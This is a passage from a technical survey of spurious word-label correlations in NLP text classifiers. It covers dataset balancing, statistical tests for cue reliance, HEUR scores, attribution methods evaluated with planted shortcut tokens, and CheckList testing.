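The number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the food and the sentiment are correlated. If α is 0.6, then 200 reviews will include, on average, 80 positive and 20 negative reviews of pizza, and 20 positive and 80 negative reviews of sushi. The word "pizza" therefore predicts a positive label with 80% accuracy. But changing "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. The label is counterfactually invariant to the food, meaning that changing the food never changes the label.

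A classifier that used only the food would have an accuracy of (1 + α)/2. This is 80% here, but 20% among reviewers for whom α is −0.6.

Two more rules choose the wording. A positive review says "was delicious" with probability β+ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. A negative review says "was disappointing" with probability β− and "wasn't delicious" otherwise. (The full grammar allows other phrases of each kind.)

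Suppose β+ is 0.9 and β− is 0.7. Among 100 positive reviews, 90 say "was delicious" and 10 say "wasn't disappointing". Among 100 negative ones, 70 say "was disappointing" and 30 say "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" appears in 120 reviews, of which 90, or 75%, are positive. "Wasn't" appears in 40, of which 10, or 25%, are positive. Other values give different correlations:

| β+ | β− | Positive share with "delicious" | Positive share with "wasn't" |
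|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, neither word gives any information about the label on its own, so word counts would not show that either one matters. But replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of every review, and so does adding or removing the negation. Whether a word is informative on its own therefore does not show whether the label depends on it. The word "pizza", for example, is informative even though the label does not depend on it.

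Only the bottom row, with α also at zero, meets the competency condition. For that to hold, reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", which nobody would expect. A larger grammar would add more such conditions. Eisenstein concludes that almost any natural text will contain word-label correlations, and that Gardner and colleagues were too narrow in attributing them to bias in how people create the data.

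Eisenstein argues that the correlations most worth removing are those between the label and words that do not affect it, such as "pizza". How often people praise pizza can easily change from one source to another, while the meaning of "delicious" rarely does. Identifying such words takes domain knowledge, such as knowing that an actor's name does not make a review positive, even if films with that actor usually get good reviews.

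Neither criterion separates "delicious" from "wasn't", because the label depends on both words and either word can be correlated or uncorrelated with it. Yet many people would say that "delicious" carries the sentiment and "wasn't" merely reverses it, and much of the early concern about cues was about negation words. Eisenstein suggests that we might find a reason to treat the two words differently by looking at many tasks at once and preferring each word to be directly informative about only a few labels.

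### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) also use negation as their main example in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, comparing it with the name of a film director. Replacing "Spielberg" in a review doesn't change the sentiment. But the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" are labelled as a contradiction, which nobody could work out without seeing the "not".

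They describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Write Y(X = x) for the label a text would have if a feature X were set to x:

Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity is how often the label changes when, in texts that have both the feature and the label, you replace the feature with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often the label appears when you add the feature to texts that have neither. Both are averages over many contexts. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so any feature that doesn't guarantee the label is spurious to some degree. An irrelevant feature, like the director's name, has low values of both, while a negation word has high necessity but low sufficiency.

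In a rough check, researchers had a language model replace features in 20 randomly chosen examples and then labelled the results themselves. The estimated probability of necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. Individual cases can differ from these averages. For example, if the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking "This will not work!", removing "not" still leaves a contradiction. Even a film title can affect the label, as when a reviewer writes that a film was on a similar level to *Titanic*.

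Irrelevant and necessary features need different tests. An investigator can swap an irrelevant feature for another of the same type and expect the prediction to stay the same. Swapping a necessary feature will often change the correct label, so a classifier that keeps its prediction may be making a mistake. For a necessary feature, the investigator needs to test whether the feature alone is enough to produce the prediction, using examples that all contain it but have different gold labels.

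Fair test examples that keep a feature but change the label are hard to construct, because something else has to change too. Joshi and colleagues showed this with word overlap, which many classifiers treat as a sign of entailment. They took models trained on MNLI and tested them on sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% right on pairs from MNLI but only 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a purpose-written challenge set. BERT got 82.5% and 12.9% respectively. Many HANS pairs require understanding passive sentences or words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI's high-overlap pairs. A low score on HANS may therefore reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

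### How much should a word count?

A classifier can give a word some weight without letting it decide the label. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) propose that a word should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the true label. In their example, a rating such as "8/10" in a film review can mislead a classifier if the rest of the review is clearly negative, but is useful evidence if the rest is ambiguous.

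They define a word's effect as the average change in the label when the word is added and everything else stays the same. Real datasets rarely contain pairs of texts that differ only in that word, so they estimate the effect by training a network to predict the label with and without the word. They then correct the estimate using the network's errors, giving more weight to texts where the word is unexpected. For example, a comment that contains "kill" but no other violent language gets a high weight because it helps to isolate the effect of "kill".

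The estimates for Civil Comments differ widely from the raw correlations:

| Word | Share of comments with the word that are toxic | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| guys | 58% | 0.1 |
| hate | 68% | 5.8 |
| racist | 75% | 14.6 |
| gay | 66% | 22.3 |

More than half of the comments containing "guys" are toxic, but the word itself has almost no effect. The high estimated effect of "gay" may mean that raters judged comments more harshly because they mentioned gay people, as Bansal and Sharma suggest. It could also come from an imperfect adjustment for the rest of the comment. If the raters were biased, matching the estimated effect would teach the classifier their bias. The method lets a developer set the target effect to zero in such cases.

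They also tested the method on IMDB reviews that contained ratings. They replaced high ratings with a marker word and deleted low ones, so that the marker alone predicted the label with 90% accuracy. In a BERT model trained in the usual way, the marker had an effect of 72 points, compared with an estimated true effect of 53. The table shows overall accuracy and the average accuracy across four groups of reviews, one for each combination of marker and gold label.

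| Training method | Overall accuracy | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| Marker deleted | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| Effect matched to the estimate | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| Effect set to zero | 89.3% | 68.0% |

Deleting the marker improved results for the groups where it was misleading but lowered overall accuracy by 10 points. Matching the estimated effect avoided this drop, but aiming for zero effect gave a better group average with almost the same overall accuracy, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer the estimate to zero. On two toxicity datasets, matching the estimate was slightly better than aiming for zero on both measures.

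### The limits of balancing a dataset

Developers could try to remove word-label correlations by balancing the dataset, adding or removing examples until every word appears equally often with each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this leaves some cues in place and, if taken far enough, removes everything worth learning.

They illustrate the first problem with a training set of four reviews:

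| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A classifier can still get every example right by memorising the word pairs. It will then classify "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good", and it has no basis for classifying "good" on its own.

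Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs of words as well. In these four reviews, however, a classifier needs the pairs to learn that "not" reverses "good". If "not good" appeared equally often with both labels, the classifier would have nothing left to learn. More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

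Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that datasets should be fully balanced. People rarely spell out everything they mean, so readers rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. Each default has exceptions, and a fully balanced dataset would include them as often as the typical cases, so a classifier could not learn the default from it. However, they think a classifier should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

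Defaults can also lead a classifier to answer when it has too little evidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't indicate whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. They recommend letting classifiers ask for more information or decline to answer, and training them on more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor.

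Partial balancing can still help, depending on how developers do it. Gardner and colleagues analysed datasets in which people had made small edits to existing texts and relabelled them. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they showed that such edits remove word-label correlations if they change the label about half the time for each word. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost none of the words in the edited questions correlated significantly with the label. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews showed no clear improvement over the originals.

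Gardner and colleagues also examined filtering, which removes examples instead of adding them. They kept only the SNLI examples that an existing method had classified as ambiguous for a model, and found far fewer correlated words than in a random sample of the same size. But filtering may remove nearly every example that contains a word like "nobody", which appears mostly with one label.

Even a balanced training set doesn't make a classifier equally accurate with and without a necessary feature. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on MNLI pairs with high word overlap, with all three labels equally common. It did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones. These often require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. In a parallel experiment, they added an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks, to some hypotheses, and the model was similarly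 accurate with and without the marks.

Attempts to erase each feature from the network's internal representation of the text produced the same contrast. Erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment, while erasing the exclamation marks made little difference.

### Asking people to sort the words

If identifying spurious words takes knowledge of the task, one option is to ask people. Wang and Culotta did this for the words with the largest weights in simple classifiers for four datasets. They called a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in choosing the label, and spurious otherwise. The two people who labelled each word agreed 96% of the time, compared with about half the time for random labelling in the same proportions. Most disagreements involved slang and abbreviations.

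| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90 | 174 |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 |

In total, 45% of these words were spurious, even though all of them were among the most influential in their classifiers.

Wang and Culotta then tried to predict the human judgements automatically. For each sentence containing a given word, they looked for a sentence with a different word in a similar context and compared the labels. A positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. A sentence about Spielberg's direction matched one about Kevin's, and both were positive, which suggests that the name "Spielberg" does not affect the label.

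They trained a second classifier on these comparisons to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Given one randomly chosen word of each kind, it ranked them correctly between 66% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. When they trained it on one dataset and applied it to another for the same task, the range was 70% to 74%. Both ranges are well above the 50% expected by chance, but the classifier is not accurate enough to replace the human judgements. Some errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

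Classifiers restricted to a ready-made list of positive and negative words did worse than those from which Wang and Culotta had removed the words predicted to be spurious. The list omitted "typo", which is a genuine complaint in a book review. It also gave "joke" a single sentiment, although "funny jokes" is praise and "this movie is a joke" is criticism.

The "joke" example shows the limits of judging words in isolation. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) uses almost the same definition but applies it to a word within a particular document. In book reviews, it treats "boring" as a cause of the label and "free" as only a correlate, although "free" often appears in negative reviews.

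High agreement between two people also doesn't show that a classifier should follow their judgement. Bell and Wang point out that perception and judgement vary between cultures, and that developers often want a system to do better than people, which may mean using evidence that people overlook.

### Where the positions differ

All of these researchers would object to a classifier that calls a review positive because it mentions Spielberg, or one that predicts contradiction whenever "not" appears, regardless of the rest of the sentence. They disagree about whether a correlation between a word and a label is itself a fault when the label really depends on the word.

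Gardner and colleagues want data in which words like "amazing" and "not" don't predict the label on their own, so that only a system that can combine words will succeed. Eisenstein replies, as do Joshi and colleagues, that these words do affect the label and that a good classifier has to respond to them. Schwartz and Stanovsky go further and want a system to learn what a word usually implies, as long as it can recognise when the context is different or gives too little information to support an answer.

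Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Removing the correlation with "amazing" makes sense for a test of language understanding, but a shop that sorts its own customers' reviews would lose accuracy for no benefit. Knowing the purpose doesn't settle whether a moderation system may treat the word "gay" as even weak evidence of toxicity. That depends on which errors its operators are willing to accept, which can't be determined from the counts or the estimated effects.

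Before testing whether a classifier relies on a word, an investigator has to state how a correct classifier would use that word. Any effect of an irrelevant word on the prediction is a fault, but a classifier should use a necessary word without letting it override the rest of the text.

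## Do the classifier's predictions follow the word correlations?

A correlation between a word and a classifier's predictions is weak evidence that the classifier has learned the word as a cue, until an investigator compares it with the correlation between the word and the gold labels. Suppose that "never" is correlated with contradiction in an NLI dataset, and that 600 of the 1,000 pairs containing it are contradictions. A perfect classifier predicts contradiction for exactly those 600, so its predictions correlate with "never" just as strongly as the gold labels do.

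### When predictions exaggerate a correlation

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) proposed this comparison for models that label images. In its example, women are 66% of the people cooking in the training labels, but 84% in the model's predictions on new images. Researchers call such an increase bias amplification. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) takes both figures from the test set, so a difference between the training and test images can't cause the gap.

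Amplification is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it can occur without one. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when classes are hard to tell apart, even the most accurate possible classifier can predict one label almost every time. For example, the pairs containing "never" might mostly concern a difficult topic on which 60% of pairs are contradictions and the text gives few other clues. The best guess for every pair on that topic would be contradiction. A classifier that recognised the topic and ignored "never" would then predict contradiction for far more than 60% of the pairs containing "never".

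*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that the amount of amplification was related to a model's accuracy, size and overconfidence and to the amount of training data, and that it could change greatly during training. Amplification seemed to occur mainly when an example's group was easier to recognise than its class. Word cues probably meet this condition often, since detecting "never" is much easier than working out whether two sentences conflict.

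The totals can also match when the classifier relies on the word. Suppose it predicts contradiction for 500 of the 600 contradictions that contain "never" and for 100 of the 400 other pairs that contain it. It then predicts contradiction 600 times, which matches the total in the gold labels, but 200 of its 1,000 predictions are wrong. To see the errors, an investigator has to look at the examples one gold label at a time.

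### The test on counter-evidence examples

The counter-evidence examples are the 400 pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions. A classifier that relies on "never" should wrongly predict contradiction for these pairs more often than for non-contradictions without the word. Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison to screen each suspected cue before they edit any text.

In this example, the classifier predicts contradiction for 100 of the 400 counter-evidence examples, or 25%. Suppose there are also 4,000 non-contradictions without "never", and it predicts contradiction for 400 of them, or 10%. A two-proportion z-test measures whether chance could explain the difference:

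z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the rate in both groups combined, 500/4,400, or 11.4%. The denominator is about 0.0166, so z = 0.15/0.0166, or about 9.0. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance.

The comparison group must also exclude contradictions. Suppose the data contain 2,000 contradictions without "never", and the classifier correctly predicts contradiction for 1,500 of them. Including them would make the rate of contradiction predictions without the word 1,900 of 6,000, or about 32%. The 25% for the counter-evidence examples would look low, and the investigator would miss the problem.

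This z grows with the number of examples, as the z-statistic for single words does, so an investigator should report both z and the difference itself, here 15 percentage points.

Accuracy on contradictions provides a second check. If a classifier predicts contradiction more often when a text contains "never", it should get a higher share of contradictions right when they contain the word. In the example, it gets 500 of 600 right with "never" (83%) and 1,500 of 2,000 right without it (75%), which fits that explanation. If it did worse with the word on contradictions too, the more likely explanation would be that texts with "never" are harder.

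Ravuru and Srivastava ran their test on the training data, where a network may have memorised the correct labels of some counter-evidence examples. It could label these correctly and still follow the cue on new texts, so examples outside the training data give a fairer test.

A classifier can also pass the threshold for a cue it doesn't use. All ten of Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI patterns showed a significant excess on both BERT and RoBERTa, including the one that neither network relied on. On IMDB, eight groups of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", showed a significant excess on BERT. Editing did not confirm that BERT relied on any of these groups, and the predicted probability changed by only 0.7 points on average.

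A negative review that contains "excellent" probably praises other things about the film too, which may make it hard to classify. Removing "excellent" leaves the other praise in place, which would explain the IMDB result.

### Confounding by other words

A confounder is a property that tends to occur with the suspected cue and also affects the predictions. For "never", the confounder might be the presence of "any", "anyone" or "anything", since people often write sentences like "He never said anything." The table below splits the same invented counts by whether the hypothesis contains one of these "any" words. All the pairs are non-contradictions, and each cell shows how many the classifier labels as contradictions.

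| | With "never" | Without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| An "any" word is present | 96 of 320 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| No "any" word | 4 of 80 (5%) | 160 of 3,200 (5%) |
| All non-contradictions | 100 of 400 (25%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) |

In each of the first two rows, "never" makes no difference. The 15-point gap in the bottom row exists because 80% of the pairs with "never" also have an "any" word, compared with 20% of the pairs without "never". The z of 9.0 correctly rules out chance, but an investigator relying on it would attribute the gap to "never" instead of the "any" words.

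Matching is one way to reduce this problem. For each pair with "never", the investigator finds a pair without it that has the same gold label and is similar in other respects, such as whether it contains an "any" word. In the example, the matched group would have 320 pairs with an "any" word and 80 without. At the rates in the table, the classifier would label 100 of these 400 pairs as contradictions, the same number as in the group with "never".

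Regression can handle more properties at once. A simple version, fitted only to non-contradictions, is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × never + c × any

where p is the probability that the classifier predicts contradiction, and "never" and "any" are 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The number e^b is the odds ratio for "never" after allowing for the "any" words. From the bottom row alone, the odds ratio is 3. In the regression it falls to 1.

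Both methods can adjust only for properties the investigator has thought to record. They also need examples in which the cue and the confounder occur separately. If "any" words appeared in every text with "never" and in no other texts, analysing existing examples could not show which of the two the classifier was using.

### Giving the classifier a single word

Another way to exclude the influence of other words is to remove them all. Gardner and colleagues did this to test whether classifiers had learned the word-label correlations that their significance test had found. They used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset with about a hundredth as many examples as SNLI.

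For each word, they made two inputs, one with the word alone as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and one with an empty premise and the word alone as the hypothesis. They averaged the classifier's probability for a given label over the two. A classifier that had learned nothing from the words' label counts should give that label about the same probability for every word, unless the word's meaning affects the answer.

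Gardner and colleagues used only words that occurred at least 20 times and assigned each to the label with which it had its highest z-statistic. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the average probability of the label was higher for the high-scoring words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. They attributed the smaller effect to the smaller dataset.

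The differences show that the SNLI classifier's outputs follow the word counts to some extent, but not how much of this comes from common words that lean only slightly towards one label, such as "for" and "to". Each top-50 group probably also contains words like "nobody" that almost always occur with one label, and a few of those could account for much of the average.

Gardner and colleagues also warn that the inputs are very unnatural. They used these inputs because swapping words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. But a network that favours contradiction when the input is only "sleeping" may give the word much less weight when there is a full premise to compare it with.

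### Can a classifier predict sentiment from "the" and "of"?

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) kept only the stop words from the texts in six datasets, shuffled them, and trained BERT on the result. Stop words are very common, mostly grammatical words, such as "and", "of" and "the". Each dataset had two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

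| Dataset | Full text | Shuffled stop words only |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% |
| SST film reviews | 92.4% | 60.3% |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% |
| Emotions in tweets | 98.4% | 57.8% |
| BoolQ yes-or-no questions | 66.9% | 63.1% |

The stop words contain information about the label in every dataset. On BoolQ, BERT does almost as well with the stop words alone as with the full question and passage. Some of this information is relevant to the task, however. The researchers took their list from NLTK, a software library, and it includes "no", "not" and "very", which can affect the sentiment of a review even when word order is lost.

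Like a partial-input baseline, this experiment tests the data, not a classifier that sees the full text. Liusie and colleagues therefore trained two networks on complete IMDB reviews and tested them on shuffled stop words. BERT scored 57.7%, and a network of the same design without BERT's earlier training on unlabelled text scored 60.0%. Both scores are above chance, but shuffled stop words are as unnatural an input as the single words.

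Their last test used complete texts. They gave each text a score for how typical its stop words were of positive reviews:

score = sum of log( P(w) / Q(w) ) over all stop words w in the text

P(w) is the word w's share of all stop words in the positive IMDB training reviews, and Q(w) is its share in the negative ones. The researchers sorted the test texts from the lowest stop-word score to the highest and plotted the running total of positive texts, first using the gold labels and then using each network's predictions. If the lowest-scoring half of the texts contained 50% of the gold positives but only 35% of the predicted ones, the predictions would be following the stop words more closely than the gold labels do.

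The most informative results came from tweets, where the stop-word pattern of IMDB no longer held. The non-pretrained network's predictions still followed the IMDB pattern and departed clearly from the gold labels, while BERT's did so only mildly. On complete texts, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% on IMDB to 71.2% on tweets, and the non-pretrained network's fell further, from 88.2% to 59.1%. That network's reliance on stop words may explain part of the difference, but pretraining also gives BERT better knowledge of words that are rare in film reviews.

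### Accuracy where the cue is right and where it is wrong

Some cues can't be tested with isolated words. The overlap between two sentences, for example, exists only if both sentences are there. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured reliance on overlap with the HEUR score, short for "heuristic":

HEUR = accuracy on cue-consistent examples − accuracy on cue-inconsistent examples

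An example is cue-consistent if the cue suggests its gold label, and the cue-inconsistent examples are the counter-evidence examples. In the opening example, the classifier that judged reviews only by the director's name would have a HEUR score of 100, and the one that ignored the name would score 0.

All of Bandel and colleagues' test examples had high word overlap, and about half were cue-inconsistent. For NLI, they trained networks on MNLI and tested them on the part of HANS that targets word overlap. They tested each network after one and after six passes through the training data, and reported the median of six training runs. The HEUR scores in the table are calculated from the two accuracies.

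| Network and passes through the data | MNLI accuracy | Cue-consistent | Cue-inconsistent | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base, 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large, 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT-large, 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
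| RoBERTa-large, 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 7.2 |

(For the last row, Bandel and colleagues print a HEUR score of 4.2, which does not match their two accuracies.)

Larger networks and longer training both reduced the HEUR score, while accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. For BERT-large, five more passes through the data added less than one point of MNLI accuracy but cut the HEUR score by 49 points. A developer who stopped training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have kept a classifier that relied heavily on overlap.

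A lower HEUR score doesn't always mean a better classifier, since random guessing would score about zero. BERT-base's score fell by 75 points, but nearly half of that came from lower accuracy on the cue-consistent examples. Although it had largely stopped following overlap, its average accuracy over the two groups rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%, barely better than guessing. RoBERTa-base lost almost no accuracy on the cue-consistent examples, so its improvement was real. The two accuracies therefore need to be reported alongside the score.

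The trends were weaker on other tasks. In paraphrase detection, a classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After one training pass, the large version of ELECTRA, a BERT-type network, had a slightly worse HEUR score than the base version (74.5 against 71.8). The large version of RoBERTa also scored worse than its base version after six passes. In a test of whether a passage answers a question, the larger ELECTRA did much better than the smaller one, but longer training made almost no difference to either.

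Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn more from rare examples. In MNLI, the examples that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of the training data. As indirect support, they measured how well networks predicted words in new sentences before fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large's error measure was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on likely sentences, but 33% lower on unlikely ones. They studied only word overlap, so the results may not apply to other cues.

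Interpreting the HEUR score also requires assuming that the two groups of examples would be equally hard for a classifier that ignored the cue. But the earlier comparison of MNLI and HANS showed that unfamiliar grammar, not just reliance on the cue, can lower accuracy on the cue-inconsistent group.

### Finding the words a classifier relies on

The tests so far all start from a suspected cue, but attribution methods can suggest new cues. These methods score each token (a word or part of a word) by how much it contributed to the classifier's prediction. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) combined such scores from many texts to find words that a sentiment classifier might be using as shortcuts.

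They first used BERT's attention scores, the weights the network gives each token when combining information from across the text. They multiplied each token's weight by the probability of the predicted label, adding a minus sign if the prediction was negative. They then averaged these products for each word over the whole dataset, rescaled the averages and took logarithms. Because some rare words scored highly by chance, they subtracted a penalty of λ / log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty.

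A word can score highly even when the classifier is right to use it, as "great" will in any good sentiment classifier. The second step therefore compares the same classifier's scores on two datasets. "Great" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. Subtracting the restaurant scores from the film scores therefore moves words like "Spielberg" to the top of the ranking.

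This also picks out legitimate words specific to one subject, such as "delicious". In the third step, Wang and colleagues replaced each remaining word with words of similar meaning and kept it on the list only if the classifier's accuracy changed noticeably. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Crowd workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences that contained it. Wang and colleagues counted the words that didn't as true shortcuts. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words.

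| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp business reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen list contained many brand names, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". But the workers judged only whether a word should matter, not whether the classifier used it. If the attention scores had picked out neutral words that didn't affect the predictions, the workers would have counted those as true shortcuts too.

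A second experiment avoided this problem by using a dataset with a known cue. The classifier had to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, in data that other researchers had adjusted so that most surgeons were men and most physicians were women. Six of the top ten words were gendered, such as "she", "his" and "ms.", and the top 50 included 9 of the 12 gendered words listed in advance.

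Comparing datasets works only if the cue is absent or weaker in one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that datasets created from similar instructions often don't meet this condition. "Nobody" is likely to matter to a classifier on both SNLI and MNLI, so the second step would treat it as genuine.

Some methods leave out the comparison. *DBR* (2025) treats the tokens with the highest attribution scores in each text as shortcut tokens. By that definition, "delicious" is a shortcut in a restaurant review if its attribution score is among the highest.

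### Checking attribution methods with planted shortcuts

Attribution methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to one prediction by a BERT sentiment classifier. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest and the fourth gave it a middling score. Nobody could tell which scores were right without knowing what the classifier was relying on, and that was unknown.

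Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting a shortcut. They added two nonsense tokens to some of the training texts and labelled those texts by the order of the tokens. In an example from Filippova and Ebert's (2022) summary of the work, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labelled negative because "zeroa" comes first. Some other texts contain only one of the tokens and keep their original label, so neither token is informative alone.

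The researchers then checked that the classifier had learned the rule. It scored close to 100% on test texts in which only the planted tokens determined the label, while a classifier trained on the original data scored 50%. A reliable attribution method should therefore rank the two planted tokens above all others.

They tested four kinds of method:

- The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent a token. The length of this list of responses is the token's score.
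- Gradient times input multiplies the responses by the token's own numbers and adds up the results.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one.
- LIME hides random sets of tokens thousands of times and fits a simple weighted sum to the changes in the prediction.

The table shows the share of the two top-ranked tokens that were planted, for SST-2 reviews and the ordered pair. The second classifier is an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

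| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, with a placeholder token as the blank | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, with 3,000 hidden versions | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Small details also mattered. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced the score from 1.00 to about 0.42. A method could also do well on a simple cue and poorly on a more complex one. On IMDB, gradient times input always found a single planted token in the LSTM, but its score fell to 0.35 when the token counted only when another was present.

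Planted cues can also be more realistic. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted actors' names into film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a text-generating network from 2019, to classify the reviews. When about 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, inserting the name associated with the opposite sentiment into test reviews reduced accuracy by an average of 33 points. When 1% contained them, the classifier got every such test review wrong.

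A misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when each name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and agreed with the label only 80% of the time. LIME distinguished the planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. A new method by Eshuijs and colleagues traces the output of the network's most influential attention components back to individual tokens. It did about as well as LIME and needed one run of the network per text instead of 3,000.

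Planted shortcuts are strong by design, so they test whether a method can find a dominant cue, but not what it highlights when there isn't one. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tested this by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of tokens with random labels. In one dataset, each text was a series of 20 full stops and commas. The classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance.

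The attribution methods still consistently favoured some tokens and positions over others. On ModernBERT, a plain gradient method selected the first token far more often than any other, while Integrated Gradients selected more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. On average, attributions depended more on position in BERT and more on the token itself in ModernBERT. Plain gradients showed the strongest position preferences in most comparisons, although gradient length had been the best way to find planted tokens in BERT.

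An attribution method can be good at finding a dominant cue and still give misleading results for a weak one. To measure a method's bias towards certain words, an investigator can train a copy of the classifier on the same texts with the labels shuffled. If a word ranks just as highly in the copy, its high rank in the original is not evidence that the classifier learned to use that word as a cue.

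## What do purpose-written test cases reveal?

An investigator who analyses existing examples is limited to what the dataset contains. Counter-evidence examples may be rare, and a suspected cue may nearly always occur with another word that could explain the predictions. Writing new test cases avoids both problems, because the investigator chooses the words in each text and knows the correct label.

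### The CheckList grid

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted black-box testing, a software engineering method in which a tester checks a program's outputs without looking at its code. The adapted method, CheckList, works on any text classifier, including commercial ones whose training data are secret. The tester fills in a grid in which each row is an ability the task requires, such as handling negation, recognising names, coping with typos or following the order of events. The columns are three types of test.

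A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple texts with known labels. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. An invariance test checks that the prediction stays the same after a change that should not matter, such as replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test checks that a change moves the prediction in the expected direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

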